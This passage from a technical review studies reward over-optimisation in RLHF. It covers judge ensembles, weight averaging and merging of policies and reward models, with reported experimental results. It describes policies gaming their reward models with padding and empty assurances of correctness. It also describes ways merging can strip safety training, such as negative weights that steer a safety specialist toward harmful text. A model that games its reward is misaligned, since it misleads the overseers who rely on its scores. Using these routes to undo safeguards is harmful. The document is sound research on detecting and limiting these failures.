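Using models from different developers doesn't necessarily solve this. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on GSM8K school mathematics without showing it the correct answers. The reward was the log-probability that a language model assigned to "Yes" when given a solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" When the model judged its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising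 but accuracy fell sharply, and the solutions filled up with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four judges: the model in training and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had found patterns of false reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

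The average in this experiment was more cautious than an ordinary mean. Averaging log-probabilities gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, so a single low probability can reduce the reward a lot. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 90% and the fourth gives it 1%, the geometric mean is 29%, while the ordinary mean is 68%. The policy could therefore gain a lot of reward by raising the fourth judge's probability. However, one of the four judges was the model in training, and the training objective had no KL penalty. Rentschler and Roberts didn't test taking the minimum or penalising disagreement, but neither would help much once most of the judges accept the same false reasoning.

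Revealing a few correct answers worked much better than adding judges. When the judge saw the correct answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended training. With 1%, it declined only slightly. This fits the theory of shared error, according to which detecting such errors requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

### Cheaper defences

Every reward model in an ensemble has to score every response during policy training. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) objects that keeping several reward models in memory is impractical when each is large, and larger reward models tend to be better. Low-rank adapters use less memory, but each one still has to score every response. The extra computation may be worthwhile, since *UMM-RM* cites a comparison in which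 adapters resisted over-optimisation better than a shared network with several scoring heads.

The simplest alternative is to search less. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that in best-of-n, expected true quality changes direction at most once as $n$ grows. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best $n$, which their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds using responses that have both a reward model score and a true score.

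Suppose a reward model ranks responses correctly, except that the top 5% are worthless exploits. Let the true quality of every other response equal its rank, as a fraction between 0 and 0.95. Choosing the top-scoring response then gives these results:

| Candidates, $n$ | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true quality | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

Even at the best choice, $n = 4$, the selected response is an exploit 19% of the time. With an ensemble whose members detect the exploits, the search could go much further. Hedging requires only one reward model, but also some true scores.

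Khalaf and colleagues also propose drawing $n$ at random, as one plus a number from a Poisson distribution, which lets a developer adjust the strength of the search smoothly instead of jumping from two candidates to three. When scores are uniformly distributed, the KL divergence of this method from the reference policy is at most 0.007 nats more than that of the ideal KL-penalised policy with the same average score. Both ideas work just as well with the merged score of an ensemble.

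Zhang and colleagues' own method, AdvPO, estimates uncertainty from a single reward model. A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, $e$, and computes the score from that list in its last layer. The uncertainty is

$$b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e},$$

where $M$ summarises the lists for all the responses in the preference data and $b$ sets the overall size. The result is large for responses unlike the training data, which is where Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles are overconfident. AdvPO then trains the policy against the worst plausible reward model, choosing one for the whole policy rather than a different one for each response. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately.

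Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from how the policy learns. Many training methods compare each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. The difference is the response's advantage, $A_j$. Training makes the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an error that flips the sign pushes the policy the wrong way. They calculate how much the last layer of the reward model would have to change to flip the sign:

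$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}.$$

Here $h_j$ is the reward model's internal representation of the response and $\bar h$ is the group's average. Their method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta_j$. With ε = 0.1, a response with Δ = 0.4 keeps 75% of its advantage, while one with Δ = 0.05 has its advantage multiplied by −1, which reverses the update.

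They compared this method with a three-member ensemble in a gold-reward experiment. The ensemble used the mean of its members' reward estimates minus a multiple of their standard deviation. They also tested AdvPO and BSPO. BSPO discourages responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. The table shows how often the final policy's responses beat reference responses, according to the gold model. The first four columns are for Reddit summaries and the last two are for following instructions.

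| Method | Pythia 1B | Qwen 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| One reward model, no added defence | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble with penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
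| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The ensemble did worse than a single reward model on all four summary tests, and with Pythia 1B the policy ended up worse than before reward training. On instructions, training on one reward model made the policies worse. The ensemble prevented most or all of that damage but brought no real improvement. SignCert-PO did best in five of the six columns.

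This is the strongest evidence against penalised ensembles, but the comparison was somewhat unfavourable to them. The ensemble had only three members, and Coste and colleagues had found that three performed noticeably worse than four or five. Ono and colleagues also gave it smaller reward models, to keep the total size similar. However, three full-size reward models did no better with Pythia 1B, at 5.9%. They didn't test a plain mean, so the penalty itself may have caused the poor results. Most of the ensemble's results come from a single training run, and Ono and colleagues wrote their own versions of BSPO and AdvPO. A separate judge, Gemma 3, ranked the methods in the same order for Pythia 1B, with the ensemble at 3.5% and SignCert-PO at 43.7%.

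The ensemble took no longer per training step than a single reward model, about 7.5 seconds with Pythia 1B, because its members were small. AdvPO took 10.9 seconds. SignCert-PO added almost no time, since it reuses numbers that the reward model has already computed. It still needs a KL penalty, and at β = 0.001 the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. It also can't correct reward model errors when Δ is high, so a padded answer with a high Δ keeps nearly all of its undeserved advantage.

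Stopping training at the right moment would have achieved most of the improvement. With Pythia 1B and one reward model, the win rate reached 55.8% during training before falling to 21.0%. A developer without a gold model would need fresh human ratings to know when to stop. Retraining the reward model on the policy's new responses during training raised the final win rate from 21.0% to 57.6%, or to 62.3% when combined with SignCert-PO.

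## Averaging the weights of reward models and of policies

A reward ensemble has to run every member on every response during policy training. Averaging the members' parameters instead gives one reward model that takes no more compute to run than a single member. Developers can average policies in the same way, so weight averaging allows the closest comparison of method between combining policies and combining reward estimates.

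### Why models with a common start can be averaged

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually produces a useless network, because networks can compute the same thing with different internal arrangements, like the attention layers with opposite signs in an earlier section. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from scratch. The two classifiers in each pair started with the same parameters but saw the data in a different order, and their average did no better than guessing. When the two runs shared an early part of their training, averaging did not reduce accuracy.

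Pretraining can serve as that shared part. Fine-tuning changes the parameters only a little, so two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network usually end up in the same basin, a region of parameter space where the loss is low throughout. Their average then lies in the basin too, and often has a lower loss than either model.

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, an image model, 72 times on the ImageNet classification task with different learning rates and other settings. They averaged the weights of all 72 models, and also built a *greedy soup*. To build it, they started with the most accurate model and went through the rest in order of accuracy, keeping a model only if adding it to the average didn't reduce accuracy on held-out images. The final soup contained five models. For comparison, they averaged the models' logits, which requires running every model.

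| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Average of all 72 models' weights | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Average of all 72 models' logits | 81.2% | 50.8% |

The average of all 72 models was slightly worse than the best single model on ImageNet because some runs had gone badly. High learning rates in particular can move models out of the shared basin. The gains were smaller on text classification. Greedy soups of T5 models beat the best single model by 0.1 to 1.4 points on four tasks, while soups of BERT, another language model, improved results on only two.

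### What an averaged model approximates

Let $f(x,\theta)$ be a network's output for an input $x$, and let $\theta_0$ be the parameters from which all the members started. If fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly, the output is nearly linear in the change:

$$f(x,\theta) \approx f(x,\theta_0) + (\theta-\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0).$$

Substituting the average $\sum_i w_i\theta_i$ for $\theta$, with weights that sum to one, gives

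$$f\Big(x,\sum_i w_i\theta_i\Big) \approx \sum_i w_i f(x,\theta_i).$$

For a reward model, $f$ is the score, so an averaged reward model should behave like the weighted mean of the individual models' scores. For a policy, $f$ is the list of logits for the next token. Each logit is the token's log-probability plus a constant, so averaging the logits and normalising gives the local product from the section on token-by-token merging.

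The two methods therefore differ even when the approximation is perfect. Training a policy on the averaged reward model targets the product over whole responses, while averaging the policies' weights gives the product one token at a time. In the earlier two-token example, responses take a side 50% of the time with the first method and 62.5% with the second.

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approximation to probabilities instead of logits, which makes an averaged policy resemble a mixture. The two versions agree for very small changes, but if one member gives a token a probability of 99% and the other gives it 50%, the mixture gives it 74.5% and the product gives it 91%. Logits seem better for larger changes, since a linear formula for probabilities can go below zero or above one.

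The choice affects their proof that an averaged policy is no further from the reference policy in KL divergence than its members are on average. This is true of a mixture but can be false of a product. In the earlier example of two people with a shared favourite response, each specialist has a KL divergence of 0.43 from a uniform reference policy, while their product's is 1.08. Plain averaging did reduce the KL divergence in the WARP experiments, so the result may usually hold, but it isn't guaranteed.

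The approximation fails when changes are large, because networks multiply parameters in successive layers. Suppose a reward model's score is $uv$, where $u$ belongs to one layer, $v$ belongs to the next, and both start at 1. If $u$ increases to 1.2 in one member and $v$ increases to 1.2 in another, both members give a score of 1.2. In the averaged model both parameters are 1.1, so the score is 1.21. If the parameters increase to 3 instead, both members give a score of 3 but the averaged model gives 4, so a change ten times as large produces an error a hundred times as large.

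Wortsman and colleagues estimate how this error affects the loss. For two models averaged with weights $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and leaving out a constant that rescales the logits, they find

$$L_{\text{weights}} - L_{\text{logits}} \approx \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\Big(-\frac{d^2 L_{\text{weights}}}{d\alpha^2} + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\Delta f)\big]\Big).$$

The second derivative is positive if the loss curves upwards on either side of the average, as in a basin, which favours averaging the weights. The other term always favours averaging the logits. It measures how much the difference between the two models' logits, $\Delta f$, varies across the possible answers, weighted by the averaged model's probabilities. It is small when the models are similar or the averaged model is confident. The estimate matched the measured differences well, except for models trained at the highest learning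 rate.

### Averaging reward models

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) tested weight averaging on reward models for summaries of Reddit posts. The reward models were PaLM models from Google, and a much larger PaLM model provided the preference labels. The researchers fine-tuned ten reward models, varying the data order, learning rate and dropout, and starting from different checkpoints of one earlier training run. They ranked the ten by accuracy on summaries written by other models, then averaged the weights of the best two, the best six or all ten. They also averaged the models' scores, but for only two models, to limit computation.

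With clean labels, averaging the weights of two reward models gave almost the same accuracy as averaging their scores, as the first-order approximation predicts. When Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, the weight-averaged model learned fewer of the wrong labels than the score average did. It was slightly less accurate on correctly labelled training examples, but up to about 2 percentage points more accurate on new summaries.

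They explain this with a simplified two-layer network in which each run either learns a feature of the text or misses it. A feature needs parameters in both layers to affect the score. If a fraction $p$ of the runs learn a feature, averaging their scores keeps a fraction $p$ of its effect. Averaging the weights multiplies the feature's parameters in both layers by $p$, so only $p^2$ of the effect remains. For example, a quirk that one run in five used to memorise wrong labels keeps 20% of its effect in the score average but only 4% in the weight average. A feature that every run learned keeps all its effect either way.

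That helps against noise, which differs between runs, but not against a shared error. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model relies on length, the averaged one probably will too. Their formula suggests that averaging weights could make a shared error worse than averaging scores would. Suppose 90% of runs learn to reward padding and 20% learn to notice a subtle factual error, and the two features are otherwise equally strong. Padding then counts 4.5 times as much as the factual error in the score average, and about 20 times as much in the weight average.

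To measure true quality during policy training, they used a larger, separately pretrained PaLM reward model as a control. The control score rose and then collapsed under every method, but averaging more reward models raised the peak and delayed the collapse. Averaging ten delayed the collapse further than averaging six but did not raise the peak, perhaps because the last four were less accurate. The policy trained on the average of two reward models' scores over-optimised early and reached a clearly lower control score than the policy trained on a reward model made by averaging two models' weights.

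The large PaLM model that had provided the labels also compared the policies' summaries directly. The best policy trained on a weight average of six reward models beat the policy before reward training 99.8% of the time, and a policy trained on the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. These win rates are good evidence that weight averaging helps, but the judge shares any bias in the labels. The 79.4% is also from a comparison with only one reward model, and an ensemble of the six models' scores might have done just as well as the weight average.

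Weight averaging has two other disadvantages that this experiment couldn't detect. It can't combine reward models from different pretraining runs, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to share fewer errors than reward models from the same run. It also gives only one score, so training can't penalise disagreement between the reward models.

### Merging experts inside one reward model

*UMM-RM* copies the feed-forward layers of one network into eight *experts*, which avoids training several complete reward models. One expert processes every token and supplies 75% of each layer's output. A router chooses two, four or six of the other seven to supply the rest. After training on preference data, the method averages the experts' weights to recover a network of the original size. The always-active expert keeps its 75% share in this average, and the method uses 1,000 preference pairs to decide how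 to divide the other 25% among the remaining experts.

Fu and Xue, who developed the method, compared it with WARM and with ensembles of four reward models, using the open 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama. They trained policies for 3,000 steps at β = 0.01 and measured quality with a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model. When four or six routed experts were active during training, the merged reward model generally led to higher gold scores than WARM or the ensembles, whether the ensembles used the mean, the minimum or the mean with a variance penalty. Gold scores still declined after their peak.

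GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, also compared the final policies' responses with those of the policies trained on ensembles:

| Merged reward model | Compared with | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four routed experts active | Mean | 11.8% | 71.1% | 17.1% |
| Six routed experts active | Mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Six routed experts active | Minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Six routed experts active | Mean with variance penalty | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

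The advantage over the plain mean is small, and with four active experts it disappears. But training the merged reward model took about two hours, compared with four for the ensemble, and scoring a batch took 382 milliseconds instead of 1,544.

Several details make it hard to rank the methods. The WARM version averaged only three reward models, while the ensembles had four members, and the pairwise comparison did not include WARM. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share their errors. The result also depended on the weight of the always-active expert. When that weight was 10%, the reward rose late in training while the gold score fell. The gold score peaked highest with a weight of 75% but ended highest with 50%.

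Averaging the experts' weights was not clearly better than keeping them separate. With six active experts, the gold score peaked higher under the merged model but then declined, while under the unmerged version it generally kept rising.

### Averaging policies trained on one reward

WARP averages policies, in three stages. Ramé and colleagues applied it to Gemma 7B, an open Google model, using a single reward model throughout.

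In the first stage, they trained two policies independently, giving them the prompts in different orders. The KL penalty for each policy used a moving average of that policy's own parameters as its reference. In the second stage they merged the policies by spherical interpolation. Writing $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ for the changes that training made to the parameters, and Ω for the angle between them, the merged parameters are

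$$\theta_{\text{init}} + \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_1 + \frac{\sin(\lambda\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_2.$$

The third stage moves the result back towards the starting parameters, usually keeping 30% of the change. The resulting model becomes the starting point for another round.

Spherical interpolation matters because the two changes were almost at right angles. A plain average of two perpendicular changes of equal length is 71% as long as either one. At λ = 1/2, the spherical formula multiplies each change by 0.71 instead of 0.5, which restores the original length.

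Under the first-order approximation, multiplying a policy's weight change by a number multiplies its log-ratio to the reference by the same number, which has the same effect as dividing β by that number. Spherical interpolation of two perpendicular changes therefore acts like plain averaging with β reduced by 29%, and keeping 30% of a change acts like making β 3.3 times as large. Consistent with this, spherical interpolation gave higher rewards at a slightly higher KL divergence in the experiments, while plain averaging mainly reduced the KL divergence.

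At any given KL divergence, moving the merged policy back towards its start gave a higher reward than stopping either training run early. Merging up to five policies further improved the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. It was important to merge independent runs, because doing the same with a policy from a single run gave a much smaller improvement, and averaging several checkpoints from that run didn't help.

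If training reached the optimum, two runs with the same reward and starting point would produce the same policy, and merging them would change nothing. So the gain must come from differences between imperfect runs. The experiment can't show that merging corrects errors in the reward model, because both policies learned from the same one. Ramé and colleagues used the largest reward model available to them, so they had no stronger one to use as the gold reward model.

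The side-by-side comparisons don't depend on the training reward. A response scored 0.5 if it was slightly better than another model's, 1 if it was better and 1.5 if it was much better, with negative scores for worse responses. The table shows average scores.

| Policy | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, version 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with a moving reference | 0.16 | 0.07 |
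| WARP, one round | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, three rounds | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, five rounds | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The improvements are consistent but modest, and they stop after the third round. By then WARP had used 46,000 training steps, compared with 9,000 for one run. Ramé and colleagues didn't test whether a single policy would have improved as much with the same number of steps. The three-round policy also scored 66.8% on GSM8K school mathematics, compared with 55.6% for Gemma version 1.1, but Google had trained that model differently, so merging may explain only part of the gap.

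Response length again shows the limits of merging policies that share a reward. At the same KL divergence, responses were longer after the third round than after the first. Ramé and colleagues trained one policy with a penalty of 0.0005 per token and merged it with a policy trained without the penalty. The merged policy wrote shorter responses and had a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence. This worked because one policy's reward contained information that the other's lacked. The approach resembles rewarded soups, which the next section covers.

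### Averaged policies as the reference

WARP's moving reference is useful without any merging of separate runs. After each training step, it moves 1% of the way towards the current policy:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow 0.99\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + 0.01\,\theta.$$

The reference therefore lags roughly a hundred steps behind the policy. This keeps each update small but lets the policy move far from its starting point over time. With a fixed reference and β = 0.1, the reward levelled off at about −0.62. With a fixed reference and β = 0.01, it matched the reward obtained with the moving reference only at low KL divergences, then levelled off at about −0.46. With no penalty, the KL divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps, and the researchers stopped the run.

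Ramé and colleagues note that Munos and colleagues (2023) and Gorbatovski and colleagues (2024) had already used moving averages as references when training on preferences. Noukhovitch and colleagues (2023) periodically restarted training from a moving average of the policy.

The closed form for the trained policy shows what the protection costs. Suppose training reaches its optimum and the new policy then becomes the reference for another round. After $K$ rounds, the policy is proportional to

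$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(K\,r(y)/\beta\big),$$

which is the policy for a fixed reference with β divided by $K$. A gradually moving reference has a similar effect, so β = 0.1 no longer limits the total distance that the policy can move. The earlier guarantee against reward errors weakens accordingly, because it depends on β and the distance from the original reference. WARP restores some of the protection by moving the merged policy back towards its start.

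Merging policies and merging rewards can still be equivalent when the reference moves. If every specialist goes through the same number of rounds, K, the product of their policies is still the ideal policy for the mean reward, but with β/K in place of β. If one specialist's reference moves faster, that specialist gets more influence than its weight implies.

### When one member is unsafe

When models are averaged, none of them can block what another contributes. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues on merging and safety alignment, whose title includes the phrase "one bad model spoils the bunch". The first-order approximation shows how that can happen.

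Suppose a prompt has one harmful and one safe response. Every safe member gives the harmful response 0.1% of the time, and one unsafe member nearly always gives it. With equal weights, an averaged policy that behaves like the product gives the harmful response at these rates:

| Members, including one unsafe | Product, unsafe member at 99% | Product, unsafe member at a billion to one | Mixture, either case |
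|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 3 | 4.4% | 91% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 10% |

Averaging dilutes a moderately unsafe member well, especially in a large group. But, as in the example of Ana and Ben, one member's influence on the product has no upper limit, whereas in a mixture it can't exceed that member's share of the responses. An average of reward models has the same weakness as the product, whether it combines scores or weights. Consensus sampling can limit the probability of the harmful response to 0.1% per attempt by abstaining.

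A greedy soup offers partial protection if the developer measures safety on held-out prompts and leaves out any model that lowers it, but only against harms that the test covers. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, SafeMERGE, which merges only selected layers to preserve safety training. The survey also warns that subtracting the change safety training made to a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

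Even averaging a model with its starting point can weaken its safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their base models. As the base model's share grew, safety scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, fell towards the base model's level of about 43–60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, and for Qwen they stayed between 60% and 62%. WARP's third stage carries a similar risk, because moving back towards the starting point undoes useful safety training along with reward exploits.

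*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* argues that such an average is inherently at least as safe as the base model. Its measurements support this for the two tests, but averaging does not guarantee it in general. In the shared-favourite example, two members each give the same response 60% of the time, and their product gives it 99.8% of the time. If that response is harmful, the merged policy is more dangerous than either member.

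### The missing comparison between the routes

None of these experiments uses the same set of reward models to compare combining the reward models with merging policies trained on each one. *WARM* averages reward models and trains a policy on the result. *WARP* averages policies that all learn from one reward model. *UMM-RM* compares several ways of merging reward models but never merges policies. Coste and colleagues came closest, but they never merged the policies they had trained on individual reward models.

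Direct preference optimisation can't be used to compare averaging policies with averaging reward models either, because each policy also serves as its own reward model. As Ramé and colleagues point out in *WARM*, averaging such policies is therefore equivalent to averaging reward models.

A fair comparison would start with one set of reward models and a gold reward not used to train them. The first group of policies would be trained on the mean score or on an averaged reward model. The second group would be trained on individual reward models, and the resulting policies would then be merged. Both groups would need the same total compute, but using all of the first group's compute on one very long run would risk over-optimisation, so the comparison should allow that group several shorter runs instead.

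The trial would also need to compare gold scores at equal KL divergence. If five specialists' weight changes are perpendicular and equal in length, their plain average moves only 45% as far from the reference policy as each specialist did. The average could then seem to resist over-optimisation only because it stayed closer to the reference policy, and a developer could also keep a policy close by training it on the merged score with a larger β.

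## Experiments with conflicting objectives

Several trials compare training one policy on a weighted sum of conflicting rewards with combining specialists trained on one reward each. The conflicts in these trials are mostly mild. Helpfulness and brevity compete only a little, because many prompts have an answer that is both short and useful. Other objectives, such as friendliness and unfriendliness, are directly opposed because no answer can satisfy both. In the extreme case, one reward is the exact negative of the other. The mean reward at equal weights is then zero for every response, so joint training and the ideal product of specialists both return the reference policy.

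### The rewarded soups hypothesis

Rame and colleagues train one specialist per reward from a shared starting point and average the specialists' parameters. Write $R_k(\theta)$ for the average reward on objective $k$ of a policy with parameters θ. Their main hypothesis is that for every objective and every set of weights λ that sum to one,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i).$$

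The right-hand side is the expected reward of a mixture that picks specialist $i$ with probability $\lambda_i$, so the hypothesis means that an averaged policy, or soup, does at least as well as the mixture on every objective. They also propose the stronger hypothesis that varying $\lambda$ traces out the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Nobody knows the true front for a large network, so they compared the soups with policies trained on weighted sums of the rewards.

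For language, they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with low-rank adapters. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other scored faithfulness to the source. To compare trade-off curves, they measured the area between each curve and an ideal point, so lower is better. Joint training did better on Reuters news, scoring 0.340 against 0.367 for the soups. On Reddit posts, the soups did slightly better, scoring 1.176 against 1.186. In image captioning, where the rewards were BLEU-1 and ROUGE, two measures of word overlap, both methods scored 0.140.

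Rame and colleagues calculated that, when users' reward weights are unknown, joint training needs many more than two runs to match a soup of two specialists. In captioning, setting λ to the user's reward weights was nearly optimal, so the developer would hardly need to tune it.

Soups clearly did better in image generation, where the two rewards were models of aesthetic taste. Giving one specialist a weight of 10% or 20% even raised the score on the other's own reward. Rame and colleagues speculate that averaging weights also reduces the variance between training runs, as it does for models trained on a single objective. Soups may also have done better because the jointly trained policy was far from its optimum. The researchers generated images only once, before training, and kept the 5,000 with the highest scores, so the policy never learned from scores for images it generated later.

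Some of the language tasks didn't involve conflicting objectives. For technical questions, film reviews and conversation, the reward models all assessed whether a response was adequate and differed mainly in architecture and training, so they were closer to noisy estimates of one goal. The soups again came close to the policy trained on the mean reward. This is nearly the comparison described as missing in the previous section, but it lacks a gold reward. The scores come from the reward models used in training, so a response that both models overrate counts as a success for either method. The responses were also at most 32 tokens long, which leaves little room for padding.

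### Where the curve sags

Soups fell behind joint training as the rewards became less alike. In captioning, training on the METEOR metric made the other metrics worse, and joint training beat the soup when METEOR was one of the two rewards. In image generation, Rame and colleagues added a third reward for avoiding unsafe images, which tended to rise as image quality fell. Joint training scored higher than the soup on the three rewards. Rame and colleagues expect soups to do poorly when rewards are fully opposed.

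Averaging the weights of specialist models may work less well when their rewards conflict. Specialists trained on opposed rewards end up with weights that are further apart, so their average may fall outside the region where networks work well. Averaging also uses the same proportions for every parameter, although some parameters may matter much more for one reward than for the other.

Their theory measures the cost of this restriction. It assumes that each reward falls with the square of each parameter's distance from the specialist's value:

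$$R_i(\theta) = R_i(\theta_i) - \sum_j \eta_{ij}\,(\theta_j - \theta_{ij})^2.$$

Suppose each of two specialists scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other's. The equal soup then scores 0.75 on both, compared with 0.5 for the mixture. Let $M$ be the largest ratio between the two rewards' sensitivities $\eta$ to the same parameter. At equal weights, the bound on how far the soup's average reward falls short of the best possible becomes

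$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{M-1}{M+1}\right)^2,$$

which is 0.03 for $M = 2$ and 0.17 for $M = 10$. However, the assumption guarantees that soups beat mixtures, because a reward of this shape always curves downwards between two specialists. The theory therefore can't predict when a soup will collapse.

A jointly trained policy can serve as an intermediate point when interpolating between two specialists. In captioning, Rame and colleagues trained one policy with the two rewards weighted equally, then interpolated between it and each specialist. This improved on the curve from interpolating between the two specialists alone, but it required a third training run.

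A test on locating objects in images shows that objectives can compete without conflicting on any prompt. Three specialists learned to find small, medium and large objects, respectively. Each object has only one size, so a perfect model could satisfy all three rewards. In practice, training for small objects made the model worse at large ones. The average of the three specialists and the jointly trained model both did about as well as the model before reward training.

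### Combining token probabilities instead

Combining the specialists' token probabilities avoids the problems of averaging distant weights, but it requires running every specialist for each token. Shi and colleagues chose the token with the highest weighted product of these probabilities at each step. They compared this method with soups and joint training, using LLaMA2-7B.

On Reddit summaries, with rewards for quality and faithfulness, the product's trade-off curve generally lay above those of the soup and joint training. For an assistant with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, the product beat the soup on every pair of objectives, but joint training did better than the product on harmlessness and humour. The product's lead over joint training on summaries is hard to interpret because the joint runs lasted only 100 batches and may have stopped short of their optimum. The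 product may also have moved further from the reference policy, but Shi and colleagues couldn't measure its KL divergence because their decoder doesn't sample.

With all three assistant objectives at equal weights, they report that the product improved the overall reward by 12.8% over the soup. In absolute terms, this is 0.44 against 0.39. The specialists' own scores provide two more benchmarks, the best single specialist and a mixture with the same weights. Here are the weighted rewards for six of the ten weightings that gave every objective some weight:

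| Weights on helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | Best specialist alone | Mixture | Product | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The product beat the soup at seven of the ten weightings, and the soup did better at the other three, which all favoured helpfulness. But at all ten, one unmerged specialist had a higher weighted reward than either, so a developer who cared only about that total would have done better not to merge.

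The total is a poor measure of balance, though. At equal weights, the best specialist was the humour one, which scored 1.64 on humour but −0.11 on helpfulness. The product scored 0.67 on humour and 0.15 on helpfulness. The ideal product also maximises reward minus a KL penalty, so it can have a lower reward than a specialist that moved further from the reference. Shi and colleagues didn't run joint training with three objectives, so the table has no column for it and we don't know whether a better compromise was possible.

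The equal soup also violates the main hypothesis behind rewarded soups. It scored 0.22 on harmlessness and 0.46 on humour, while the mixture would have scored 0.31 and 0.60. It beat the mixture only on helpfulness, with 0.49 compared with 0.32.

In one experiment, Shi and colleagues measured performance with standard benchmarks instead of reward models. They combined three models from the Tülu family: two with 13 billion parameters, tuned for safety and general quality, and one with 7 billion, tuned for coding. At equal weights, the combination scored 55.7% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, while no single model exceeded 49.4%. But it solved only 22.0% of the coding problems, fewer than any of the three models alone. Putting 75% of the weight on the coding model raised the coding score to 45.1%, slightly above that model's own 41.7%.

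The school mathematics score rose from the coding model's 33% to 44% at that weighting, but both larger models had scored higher than 44% on their own. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from adding larger models. There was no jointly trained model for comparison.

### Negative weights

The weights in a product can be negative as long as they sum to one. With weights of 2 and −1, the merged policy is proportional to $\pi_1^2/\pi_2$, which favours responses that the second specialist avoids. Shi and colleagues tried this with one specialist for helpfulness and one for harmlessness:

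| Weights on helpfulness, harmlessness | 1, 0 | 2, −1 | 3, −2 | 4, −3 | 5, −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 7.28 | 7.45 | 8.59 | 8.68 | 7.49 |
| Harmlessness score | −8.26 | −11.96 | −13.47 | −13.78 | −14.88 |

The merged policy became steadily more harmful, although nobody had trained a model to cause harm. Anyone who can run both specialists can therefore use the safety specialist to steer the output toward harmful text as well as away from it. Soups with the same weights still produced readable text at 2 and −1, but they repeated a single word at 3 and −2.

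Moderate negative weights can be useful in a soup when the specialists differ in only one respect. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve competitive programming problems, with rewards that differed in how large the test inputs could be. A loose reward accepted slow programs if they passed small tests, while a strict one also required programs to pass large tests within the time limit. On hard problems, stricter rewards led to fewer programs that ran out of time or memory but more wrong answers, and the share of problems solved hardly changed.

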